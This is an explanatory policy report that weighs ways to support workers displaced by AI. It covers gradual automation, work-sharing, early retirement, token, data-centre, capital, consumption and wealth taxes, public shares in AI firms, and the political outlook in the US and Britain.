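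Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that displaced workers often cannot borrow to support themselves while they look for a new job. Firms have no reason to consider this as they decide when to automate, so they automate too fast. In their model, a government can make society better off by slowing automation, even if it does not care about inequality. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* and favour temporary taxes on new technology that fade as workers adjust.

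Both arguments hold only if governments cannot support displaced workers well enough in other ways. Slowing a useful technology delays cheaper goods and better services for everyone, so good unemployment insurance would be a better solution if it reached people in time.

The example also depends on the 25 vacancies a year. Without them, gradual replacement gives the 100 workers an extra year and a half of wages on average, but they all still end up out of work. Slowing layoffs therefore helps most when new jobs are appearing but cannot absorb everybody at once. If jobs stay scarce, it still delays unemployment, but the government eventually needs another policy.

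### Shorter weeks and earlier retirement

If the shortage of jobs lasts, governments could share out the remaining work. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of what 100 full-time employees do. Their company can keep 80 people on 40 hours a week or all 100 on 32 hours. At the same hourly wage, people working 32 hours lose a fifth of their pay, which many households can't afford. If weekly pay stays the same, the company spends as much on wages as before, and a competitor that dismisses 20 people can undercut it. Shorter hours at the same weekly pay would therefore have to cover a whole industry, through law or a union agreement.

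In 1982, France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their monthly pay. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than people already on shorter hours, because they now cost more per hour. Productivity did not rise enough to offset the cut. AI might raise it enough to make shorter hours at the same pay easier to afford. Recent trials of four-day weeks do not settle whether shorter hours would create jobs, because they have usually aimed to get the same work done in less time, which leaves the company no need to hire.

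Older workers could also retire sooner. Dynan and colleagues suggest that in a permanent shortage of jobs, Congress might lower the ages for full Social Security pensions, now 67, and Medicare, now 65. Congress created Social Security in the 1930s partly to open up jobs for younger people. The average Social Security pension is nearly $25,000 a year, about half the wage in Pressley's guaranteed jobs.

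Economists have usually doubted that early retirement creates openings, because comparisons across rich countries show that young people do no better where older people leave work early. But those comparisons come mostly from ordinary times. Tito Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen studied Italy in a bad job market, after a 2011 reform made people wait longer for their pensions, and found that the firms with the most staff affected hired fewer young workers.

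With AI, an employer might not replace a person who retires. An insurer that is already shrinking its claims department by not filling vacancies would welcome a few more departures, and the government would be paying pensions without opening any jobs. The policy would work better in hospitals and schools, which still need people, but losing experienced staff would also do the most harm there.

Early retirement is easier to justify for older people who have already lost their jobs. A 63-year-old claims handler whom nobody will hire gains an income and, if the German results apply, a status that other people respect. Hetschko and colleagues caution against making early retirement compulsory, because people benefit only if they accept that they have retired. A 63-year-old who still wants to work would be better off with a public job.

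## Who would pay?

The policies described so far differ enormously in cost. Wage insurance for a million people a year might cost $5.6 billion, while a minimum income near the poverty line would have a net cost of $784 billion. New taxes on AI could probably pay for the cheaper policies, but the expensive ones would need a tax on something much bigger, such as all consumer spending or all income from capital.

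### Why revenue would fall behind

The US government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. A single office worker who earns $85,000 and has no other income costs the employer about $91,500, because the employer pays half of the payroll taxes. The federal government collects about $13,000 in payroll taxes and roughly $10,000 in income tax. If software does the job instead, most of the $91,500 could become income for the owners of the company, or of the firms that supply the software and computers. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income from AI. On $91,500 that is about $13,700, so federal revenue would fall by about $9,000 a year while the worker claimed benefits.

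The 15% is a rough figure. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 10% on new investments that earn just enough to be worth making, partly because companies can deduct the cost of equipment immediately. They assume 28% on older assets and unusually high profits, which combines the 21% corporate tax with a tax of about 9% on what shareholders gain from the rest. The 9% rate is low because shareholders owe nothing until they sell, and if they keep the shares until they die, their heirs never owe tax on the growth up to that point. An even split between the 10% and 28% rates gives 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion.

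OpenAI warned in April 2026 that AI could expand profits and capital gains while eroding the payroll taxes that help fund Social Security and health care, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*. Raising the tax on wages would eventually stop helping, because the most that any wage tax can raise falls towards zero as a share of output as capital's share of income approaches 100%, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

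### Four budgets for 2056

Faster growth would help the budget, but probably not enough. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimated how four AI scenarios would change that projection. In the first three, AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private sector by half a percentage point, and in the fourth by a full point.

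| Scenario | GDP after 30 years, against the forecast | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) | Change from the forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 16% higher | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 | −39 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 16% higher | None | Richest fifth | 126 | −49 |
| 3. Some jobs go and new ones appear | 16% higher | 2% | Richest fifth | 126 | −49 |
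| 4. Capital wins | 35% higher | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 | −49 |
| 4, with top earners' wages sharing the gains | 35% higher | 6% | Richest fifth, as wages and capital income | 81 | −94 |

Debt falls further when the rich get all the gains because they pay higher tax rates. The richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax on average, compared with 20.6% for all households.

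The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second, yet debt falls by the same 49 points. All the extra income goes to capital, so the government collects 15% of it instead of 25.9%. By 2056 that income would be about a quarter of GDP, and the lower rate would cost the government roughly 2.8% of GDP a year. If top earners' wages shared in the gains, the 25.9% rate would apply and debt would fall by 94 points. That is the only case in the table where debt ends up lower than it is today.

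In the first scenario, only 2 points of the 39-point improvement come from higher revenue relative to GDP. About 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP, partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not with GDP. Congress would have to let spending fall relative to GDP. Over the past six decades, it has kept revenue and much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, most of the improvement would disappear, which is why Dynan and colleagues call the gain at least partly illusory.

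The figures also leave out any new help for displaced workers. If Congress borrowed 2% of GDP a year to pay for it, and interest and economic growth cancelled each other out, the debt would rise by roughly 60 percentage points of GDP over 30 years. That is more than AI reduces the debt in any of the four main scenarios. The third scenario is especially favourable to the budget because Dynan and colleagues assume that the people still in work make up for all the lost labour.

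### A tax on tokens

House Democrats Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. AI models process text in short chunks called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. A token tax is a tax on AI use, based on the number of tokens or the money charged for them. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliates, whichever was more, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that. The money would go into a trust fund for jobs in fields such as child care, health care and house building.

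If the companies' taxable revenue were $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion. That would pay the wages of about 115,000 full-time workers at the $25 an hour in Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee, while more than 7 million Americans are unemployed. It would cover wage insurance for a million people a year, but less than 1% of the $784 billion minimum income. To fund the minimum income with a 3% tax, AI companies would need $26 trillion in revenue, not far short of American GDP.

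The founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo says the company would willingly pay a higher rate of 10% on its AI use. Even at that rate, the tax would raise $20 billion, less than 3% of the cost of the minimum income.

Some supporters also want the tax to slow AI down. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center in Washington, argue that a tax cannot both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because the less AI companies use, the less there is to tax. Casar's starting rates would barely slow AI use. If AI could do the $85,000 worker's job for $10,000 a year, a 3% tax would add $300. The tax would have to exceed 800% before keeping the worker was cheaper. At these rates, the tax is therefore unlikely to do much to hold back a useful technology, as critics fear, or to save jobs, as some supporters hope.

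Defining AI is a more serious problem. An office software package might cost $30 a month with an AI assistant included, and the seller would have a strong incentive to attribute only $1 of that to the assistant. An insurer could also replace its claims staff with a free model run on its own computers. The insurer would probably owe nothing, because it is not an AI company and bought no tokens.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when households buy AI for their own use. If businesses paid too, an insurer would pass on the tax on its claims software and a hospital would pass on the tax on its records system, so one patient could pay several times. A value-added tax avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases. But companies replace workers by using AI in their businesses, which is the use Casar and his colleagues most want to tax. A tax on household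 subscriptions would be more efficient, but the employers who gained from the layoffs would pay nothing directly.

### A tax on data centres

Governments could also tax data centres, which are easier to find than tokens. In August 2026, Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee published a *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. Operators would pay a low single-digit percentage of what they earn from selling data-centre services. The staff expect the biggest technology companies to pay most of the tax, since those companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centres this year.

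A company that runs AI models in its own data centre sells no data-centre services, so a simple sales tax would miss it. The staff would estimate a minimum amount of sales from the centre's costs plus a profit margin. If a centre cost $1 billion a year to run and the margin was 20%, the operator would be taxed on at least $1.2 billion of sales and would owe at least $36 million at a 3% rate. This rule would cover operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and centres that mainly serve customers spending at least $2 billion a year. Smaller operators would pay less on equipment that predates 2024, and some local ones would pay nothing.

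The tax would also fall on data centres that stream films and store hospital records. The staff plan to exempt internet infrastructure and small corporate IT departments, but they would not try to separate AI from other computing. Taxing both makes the tax harder to avoid, though many companies that have displaced no one would also have to pay it.

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a simpler tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centres use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That would mean taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. Her bill would spend the money on purposes such as affordable housing and public land, so it would do little to help displaced workers directly.

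Wyden's staff would also end several tax breaks for new data centres. The largest lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of over the equipment's life. Critics of the present system, including Bill Gates, rightly say it encourages companies to replace people with machines. Immediate deductions are only part of the reason, since companies can deduct wages immediately too. The clearest difference is that payroll tax applies to workers and not to software. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, would keep the immediate deduction and tax the resulting profits. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy would change the deduction rules to put AI and workers on a roughly equal footing.

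The Tax Foundation also warns that Wyden's plan could push data centres abroad, because it would not tax foreign ones. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres, though they would tax data centres in space that serve American customers. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also worries about driving the industry overseas. But he expects companies to build American data centres even without subsidies, and would abolish the subsidies first. These points favour ending the tax breaks over adding a new tax. Companies would find it harder to escape a tax on what American customers buy, because they cannot move those customers abroad.

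### Taxing capital income in general

Gordon and Patel would tax all income from capital more heavily instead of creating a separate AI tax. The government would not need to decide which profits came from AI, and the insurer with the free model would pay too. In the fourth scenario, taxing AI's capital income at 25.9% instead of 15% would raise about 2.8% of GDP a year by 2056, close to the 2.7% that the minimum income would have cost in 2024. The revenue estimate assumes that companies would invest just as much as before, which is optimistic.

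Congress could start with existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate to earlier levels, and end the rule that wipes out capital gains at death. He notes that current taxes already reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%, even when that income includes gains on shares they have not sold. OpenAI's April blueprint includes similar ideas. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that the company suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest, measures aimed at lasting profits from AI, and new taxes "related to automated labor". *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these ideas as a starting point for discussion. Most of these taxes would fall on investors and companies of every kind,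 so they would cost OpenAI less than a tax on AI alone that raised the same amount.

The main economic objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood separate the return an investor needs from anything above it. If a company would build a data centre for an 8% return but earns 30%, a tax on the extra 22 points would not have stopped it. Economists call that surplus a rent, and Korinek and Lockwood would tax it heavily.

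The rents are hard to identify. Suppose ten investors each put $10 million into AI start-ups, nine lose everything, and the tenth ends up with $110 million. The winner appears to have received a huge windfall, but the ten together earned only 10%. A tax on the winner that gave nothing back to the losers would discourage such investments.

Capital can also move. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, warn that a small country could lose jobs to AI while the profits went to a company based elsewhere. If the country raised taxes, companies and rich residents might shift profits or leave. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading AI developers and many of their customers are there. For other countries, Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*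 proposes building on the existing global minimum tax so that the most profitable companies pay higher rates wherever they operate. This would require agreement among governments that are competing over AI.

Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also simulated how much growth rich countries would need to pay for higher unemployment. They found that an extra 1% of growth a year would cover the added spending in every country, even if unemployment rose by 20 percentage points. But they assumed that tax revenue would grow in step with GDP regardless of who received the income, so the result doesn't account for the shift from wages to capital.

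A wealth tax would raise money without waiting for shareholders to sell. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have backed a Californian proposal to take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. They cite estimates that California's billionaires paid only about 0.2% of their wealth a year in income tax from 2023 to 2025. The Cato Institute replies that most countries that tried wealth taxes have repealed them, after widespread avoidance and high administrative costs. A national wealth tax might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Ending the rule on gains at death seems the better first step because it closes the largest gap without valuing everyone's property each year.

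### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if AI displaces most labour. These taxes apply to money from wages, dividends and past fortunes, because people eventually spend it. Someone who became rich from AI shares before the tax began would still pay when they spent the money, and would owe no extra tax for saving it first.

A national VAT could raise a lot of money even at a modest rate. Americans spend about $20 trillion a year on goods and services. If the tax covered half of that, a rate of 8% would raise about $800 billion, enough to fund the minimum income. Average prices would rise by about 4%, so a $16,000 payment would buy what roughly $15,400 buys today. Poor people would pay VAT too, but they would receive far more than they paid.

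Very rich people would pay little relative to their wealth. A billionaire who spent $10 million a year would pay less than $400,000, and the rest of the fortune would keep growing, along with the political influence it buys. Dynan and colleagues suggest exempting a moderate amount of spending so that the tax falls mostly on people with a lot of capital, although the smaller tax base would require a higher rate to raise the same revenue.

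Korinek and Lockwood also argue that if AI systems one day controlled much of the economy and reinvested what they produced, a consumption tax would miss that output because no human would be spending the money. They would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. They think taxes on computing power and robots make sense only in that distant economy, since today such taxes would discourage investment that still benefits people.

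### Owning part of the companies

A government that owns shares receives part of the profits without taxing them. Dynan and colleagues give several reasons to prefer this to a tax. Companies try hard to reduce their taxes, but they want to pay their shareholders. A later Congress could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away the public's shares. People may also see a dividend as something they own instead of a handout.

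Senator Bernie Sanders has the largest plan. It would require any company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year to make a one-time transfer of half its shares to a national fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The fund would pay Americans a yearly dividend of 5%. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the stake at $7 trillion, so the dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,000 a year for each American. A half stake of that size implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, so the plan must reach well beyond specialist AI developers. Companies just below the revenue threshold would owe nothing, which would give them a strong reason not to sell more AI. Investors might also doubt that the tax would happen only once.

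OpenAI has discussed giving the government a much smaller stake of up to 5%, and hopes other AI developers will do the same. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* explains that the shares could start a public wealth fund, proposed in OpenAI's blueprint, that would invest in a range of companies and pay the returns to citizens. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth a one-time total of about $150 per American. The government would also have a financial interest in OpenAI when deciding whether to restrict its models.

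Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. It would start only when AI was visibly harming workers. Bores's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists as possible triggers a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, squeezed wages in affected industries, and rapid productivity growth without new jobs. The first trigger would need adjusting because an ageing population also lowers that share. The money would go to direct payments, retraining and public oversight of AI. Bores has not said how large the payments would be.

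Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) lists a token tax, shares in AI companies and changes to the tax code as funding sources. The shares would come as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a company's shares trade at $100 and the government can buy them at $500, the warrants pay nothing unless the price passes $500. At $800, each warrant is worth $300. Taxpayers risk no money, and the companies give up little unless they become enormously valuable.

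Bores expects that to happen when AI is replacing human labour, so the money would arrive when people needed it. But competition might drive the price of AI so low that employers replaced millions of people while no developer became rich. The warrants would then be worthless, and the token tax would raise little.

The table compares the proposals for which a rough sum is possible with the $784 billion cost of the minimum income.

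| Source of money | How the sum works | Yearly revenue | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas's electricity tax | Her own estimate | $1.76 billion | 0.2% |
| Casar's AI tax at its lowest rate | 3% of an assumed $200 billion | $6 billion | 0.8% |
| Sanders's fund | 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | 45% |
| National VAT | 8% of half of consumer spending | $800 billion | 102% |

A less drastic fund could buy its shares. If Congress borrowed to do so, it would be betting that the shares would earn more than the interest on the debt. Congress would also have to decide whether the fund should invest in privately held companies. These own about 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, so a fund limited to listed shares could miss much of the early growth in AI. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could begin with modest purchases now, or set a trigger to start buying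 when capital's share of income passes a certain level. They worry that if Congress waits for proof, the people who gained most will be powerful enough to block the fund.

### Individual accounts

Congress could also put the shares in people's own accounts, as Anthropic proposes. How much the accounts helped displaced workers would depend on the withdrawal rules. Some people would have nothing left when they lost their jobs if they could sell at any time, while a displaced 40-year-old would get no help if the money could not be withdrawn until old age.

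Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues suggest a compromise for countries where households already save a lot. People could withdraw part of their long-term savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government declared a serious and prolonged rise in unemployment. Where savings are low, they suggest that governments encourage people to save more and give most of the help to those who own little capital.

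Accounts would also have to grow very large to replace a wage. A $1,000 deposit at birth that grew by 5% a year after inflation would be worth about $2,400 at 18. To pay out $15,000 a year at a 4% return, an account would need $375,000. Giving every American that much would take about $127 trillion, roughly 70% of everything American households own.

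## Which proposals could become law?

No American law yet pays people specifically for losing their jobs to AI, and Congress has not passed any of the new taxes that might fund such payments. Bills to collect data and expand training have a fair chance of passing in the next two years. Higher unemployment benefits would probably require a recession or a new president, and a universal basic income (UBI) seems even further off.

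### What Congress has and has not done

The existing measures closest to these proposals are in a Republican tax and spending law of July 2025, which had little to do with AI and also cut Medicaid. The law created the federal investment accounts for newborns that Anthropic wants to build on, and it opened Pell Grants, the main federal aid for students on low incomes, to courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. Displaced workers need short courses, but the grants generally depend on family income in an earlier year, so a laid-off office worker may get nothing at first.

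Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, by GovAI's count. One is the layoff-reporting bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, and another would set up a commission on the future economy. The bills focus on measuring AI's effects and on training, through pilots, grants and tax credits for employers. GovAI sees a risk of spending heavily on job losses that never happen, and a risk of leaving workers without support if they do. The bills do much more to avoid the first risk than the second. GovAI thinks a fuller response would also strengthen unemployment insurance and plan for AI that drastically changes the job market.

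Democrats have since proposed much larger measures. One, Senator Mark Kelly's bill, would tax large technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund". Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say it would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

| Measure | Backers in Congress | Status in early December 2026 |
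|---|---|---|
| Accounts for newborns; Pell Grants for short courses | Republicans | In force |
| Compulsory reports on AI layoffs | Hawley (Republican), Warner (Democrat) | Introduced |
| Voluntary data on how people use AI at work | Warner (Democrat), Budd (Republican) | Introduced |
| Longer and higher unemployment benefits, Transition Wages, jobseeker's allowance | Wyden and three other Democrats | Introduced in October |
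| AI Horizon Fund | Kelly (Democrat) | Introduced in September |
| Tax on AI companies to fund public jobs | Casar, Jacobs and Foushee (Democrats) | Introduced in August |
| Guaranteed job at $25 an hour | Pressley (Democrat) | Non-binding resolution, reintroduced in September |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Little time remains, and members also face an 11 December deadline for funding the government, as Skinner and Feldman (2026) report in *Democrats Lay Out Priorities for New Congress After Midterm Wins*.

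### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will have about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to an Associated Press estimate cited in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Their Senate caucus will have 56 of 100 members, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). Ron Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee, which handles both unemployment insurance and taxes, so his bill should at least get a hearing.

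Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, and Democrats used that route in 2021 to extend pandemic unemployment benefits. But Donald Trump can veto either kind of bill until January 2029. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to reach two-thirds of both chambers.

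It is also unclear how highly Democrats rank income support. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes plans to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, require independent testing of advanced models and settle when AI companies are liable for harm, but none to help displaced workers. New members who spoke to Newsweek mostly named health care, housing and childcare as priorities. Denise Powell of Nebraska wants to reverse the 2025 Medicaid cuts, and doing so could help laid-off Americans as much as most bills with AI in the title.

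Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that AI legislation is much more likely than people expect, because Democrats can attach it to bills that must pass every year. He was talking about regulation, but the same route would suit the Warner–Budd data bill, which costs little and has the support of the largest AI companies.

A crisis would improve the other proposals' chances. In March 2020, senators voted 96 to 0 for the law that created the $600 supplement and the $1,200 payments, and Trump signed it. Republican objections to generous support evidently depend on the circumstances. However, the pandemic closed businesses within days, and almost everyone agreed on the cause. If AI raised unemployment as slowly as Goldman Sachs expects, Congress might never reach a point where it had to act. Dynan and colleagues similarly expect faster disruption to bring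 more public pressure for a response.

### What voters say they want

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. In the Pew survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

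About three-quarters of adults fear job losses from AI, according to a Brookings average of several polls. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, respondents expected AI to speed up growth without adding jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

Which policy Americans would choose is less clear. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, surveyed 12,000 Americans, of whom 39% chose guaranteed jobs, 31% a universal payment and 30% neither. The sample is large enough that chance cannot explain the eight-point gap, but neither option had a majority. Ramamurti is also not neutral, since he has endorsed Kelly's bill.

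Polls that ask about one policy at a time find much higher support. In a July survey, 69% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That doesn't mean public ownership is more popular than guaranteed jobs, since people can approve of several policies in separate questions but pick only one when asked to choose. Respondents also had little reason to see a personal downside unless they considered that their pension funds might own AI stock.

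CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, shows people arguments for and against each idea. Its *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 proposals, from wage insurance to a sovereign wealth fund. CSAIP concedes that some of the policies big enough to match the problem will struggle to win public support, and argues that politicians should be honest about this.

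Voters in Switzerland and Hamburg have rejected basic income proposals in referendums. Over three-quarters of Swiss voters opposed a national scheme in 2016, according to City AM. The proposed text left the amount to parliament, though campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a trial that would have paid about 2,000 residents for three years, and roughly 63% were against. The Hamburg result is more discouraging for supporters, because the trial would have cost little and was meant only to find out what would happen. However, neither vote took place amid mass job losses, and Swiss unemployment was about 3% in 2016.

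Fear of automation may not by itself change people's policy views. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments, published in 2019, that told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The workers became more convinced of the threat, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not change. People who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may well respond differently from people who have read a few paragraphs about the danger, so the experiments are better evidence of how warnings affect opinion than of what voters would do after large layoffs.

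### Who supports what

Unions focus mainly on work and on having a say in how employers use AI. Teamsters leader Sean O'Brien praised Kelly's bill for its focus on "the dignity of work" and for giving workers a place in decisions. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers welcomed the fact that technology companies would pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, wants stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason.

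AI companies accept that governments will need to do more, and prefer broad taxes and funds to charges on AI alone. Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's April blueprint both include public wealth funds as an option. City AM reports that Sam Altman, who helped pay for OpenResearch's basic income trial, said in April that he no longer believed in basic income as much.

Other large employers have publicly backed retraining. General Motors, UPS, IBM and Bank of America are among the companies working with RAISE US, Gina Raimondo's nonprofit, which is also exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people in work, according to Boak. Raimondo has called UBI "the end of America". She has applauded Kelly's bill, although Amazon and Microsoft, two of her main partners, would probably have to pay the tax. In December, a bipartisan task force run by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive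 Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked government, employers and unions to design or carry out 19 recommendations, ideally within 12 to 24 months. They cover labour data, access to AI, education, support for workers and the distribution of gains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*.

Small-government critics, such as Phil Gramm and his co-author Solon, think this kind of help slows the move into new jobs. The Cato Institute would rather end subsidies for data centres than add taxes. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, wanted to use the last weeks of the old Congress for a package on debt, spending and tax relief. Some Republican states have gone further. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws in 2023 or 2024 that ban cities and counties from running guaranteed income programmes.

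Arkansas is also one of the first four states to work with RAISE US, and that pairing is a fair guide to where these groups agree. Nearly all of them can support better data and training that leads to an actual job, and Brookings points out that paid apprenticeships are flourishing in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. Training is also easier to support because it requires effort from recipients and little money from any company. However, large training programmes have a weak record, so training is one of the harder policies to make work, even though it is the easiest to agree on.

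Ownership is the more surprising area of overlap. Republicans created the accounts for newborns, and Democrats such as Cory Booker had long proposed something similar for poorer children. Trump's administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by June 2026 policymakers were exploring government stakes in AI companies as Trump prepared to host their leaders. Bernie Sanders wants half of each company's shares, while OpenAI has discussed up to 5%. A small stake may be easier to get than a token tax because companies can agree to it, but paying the returns to citizens would still need a law.

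The parties could find it easier to agree on who should not get help. Greg Casar and 12 other House Democrats filed a resolution in October against any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. Manríquez (2026) writes in *‘Let Them Fail’* that under the resolution, failing companies would go to bankruptcy court, executives would give back their gains, and workers would get safety-net support. Such a collapse would be a different problem from AI displacement, but the laid-off workers would need much the same benefits.

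### Britain and other countries

In January, Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times that the government was weighing a basic income for workers in industries that AI threatens. He spoke of "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning, and had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*).

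Supporters of basic income became more hopeful when Andy Burnham, who once described it as an idea "whose time has come", became prime minister. Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) notes that Westminster has so far soundly rejected the idea. City AM puts the cost of giving every adult the basic rate of Universal Credit, around £400 a month, at more than £200 billion a year. Taxes would recover much of that, but opponents would use the gross figure.

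The government has instead turned to conditional help for the young. In November it backed a review by Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, that proposes a means-tested Youth Allowance with obligations. Young people could work part-time for a while before their payments fell. Milburn wants to spend up to £5.8 billion a year on jobs, training and employment support, and to restrict some disability benefits for under-25s, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Urged to Spend Billions on Youth Jobs* (2026). He aims to cut the share of young people who are not in work, education or training to 5%.

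Lee (2026) objects in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, published by the basic income network BIEN, that a payment which shrinks as people earn more keeps the bad incentives Milburn wants to remove, and that administration will use up part of the money. The first point is only partly right, since a UBI needs higher taxes, which also take a share of extra earnings. The plan does target people who have not found a first job, the group AI seems to be hurting most.

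Two small countries have gone further with cash payments, though neither did so because of AI. Ireland began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in 2022, choosing them by lottery, and the government decided in 2025 to make the scheme permanent. It covers only a small share of artists, one of the occupations that AI now threatens. The Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, started a basic income for every citizen living there in late 2025. It pays roughly $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance, so, as in Alaska, residents did not have to vote for a tax on themselves.

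### Why some programmes last

Franklin Roosevelt insisted on a payroll tax for Social Security partly to protect the program. With workers paying in, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". About 70 million people now draw benefits, and most other adults have paid in and expect to draw benefits later. Brookings cites Social Security and Medicare as bargains that can outlast terms of office.

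Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached so few workers that hardly anyone else expected to need it. It therefore had few defenders, and members of Congress risked little by letting it lapse. A programme only for people displaced by AI would start with the same weakness, even if it were better designed than TAA, because most voters would never meet anyone who had used it.

A programme that reaches nearly everyone can still lapse. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit and paid it monthly to the families of about 60 million children. Child poverty fell to 5.2%, the lowest on record. But the increase expired at the end of that year, Democrats lacked the votes to renew it, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022. Families had received only six monthly payments, probably too few for them to see the money as theirs.

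Pensioners were used to Britain's winter fuel payment after decades of receiving it. When the government limited it to the poorest pensioners in 2024, about ten million people lost it, and ministers restored it to most of them within a year. Services open to everyone can build similar public loyalty, which is one reason no British government has tried to charge for seeing a doctor.

Some narrow programmes survive. The earned income tax credit goes only to workers on low pay, yet presidents of both parties have expanded it since 1975, probably because recipients have to work. In 1998, Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that countries which spread benefits widely reduced inequality more than countries which targeted the poor, because the middle class was willing to pay for larger budgets. Later studies with newer data found a much weaker relationship.

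Unemployment insurance has weaker political support than Social Security, even though people earn the right to both. Most claimants leave within months and do not think of themselves as a group, while employers pay the tax every year and notice when it rises. After the Great Recession emptied their funds, several states cut the number of weeks of benefits instead of raising the tax. Wyden's national minimum would stop states from doing that again, which may matter as much as the higher payments.

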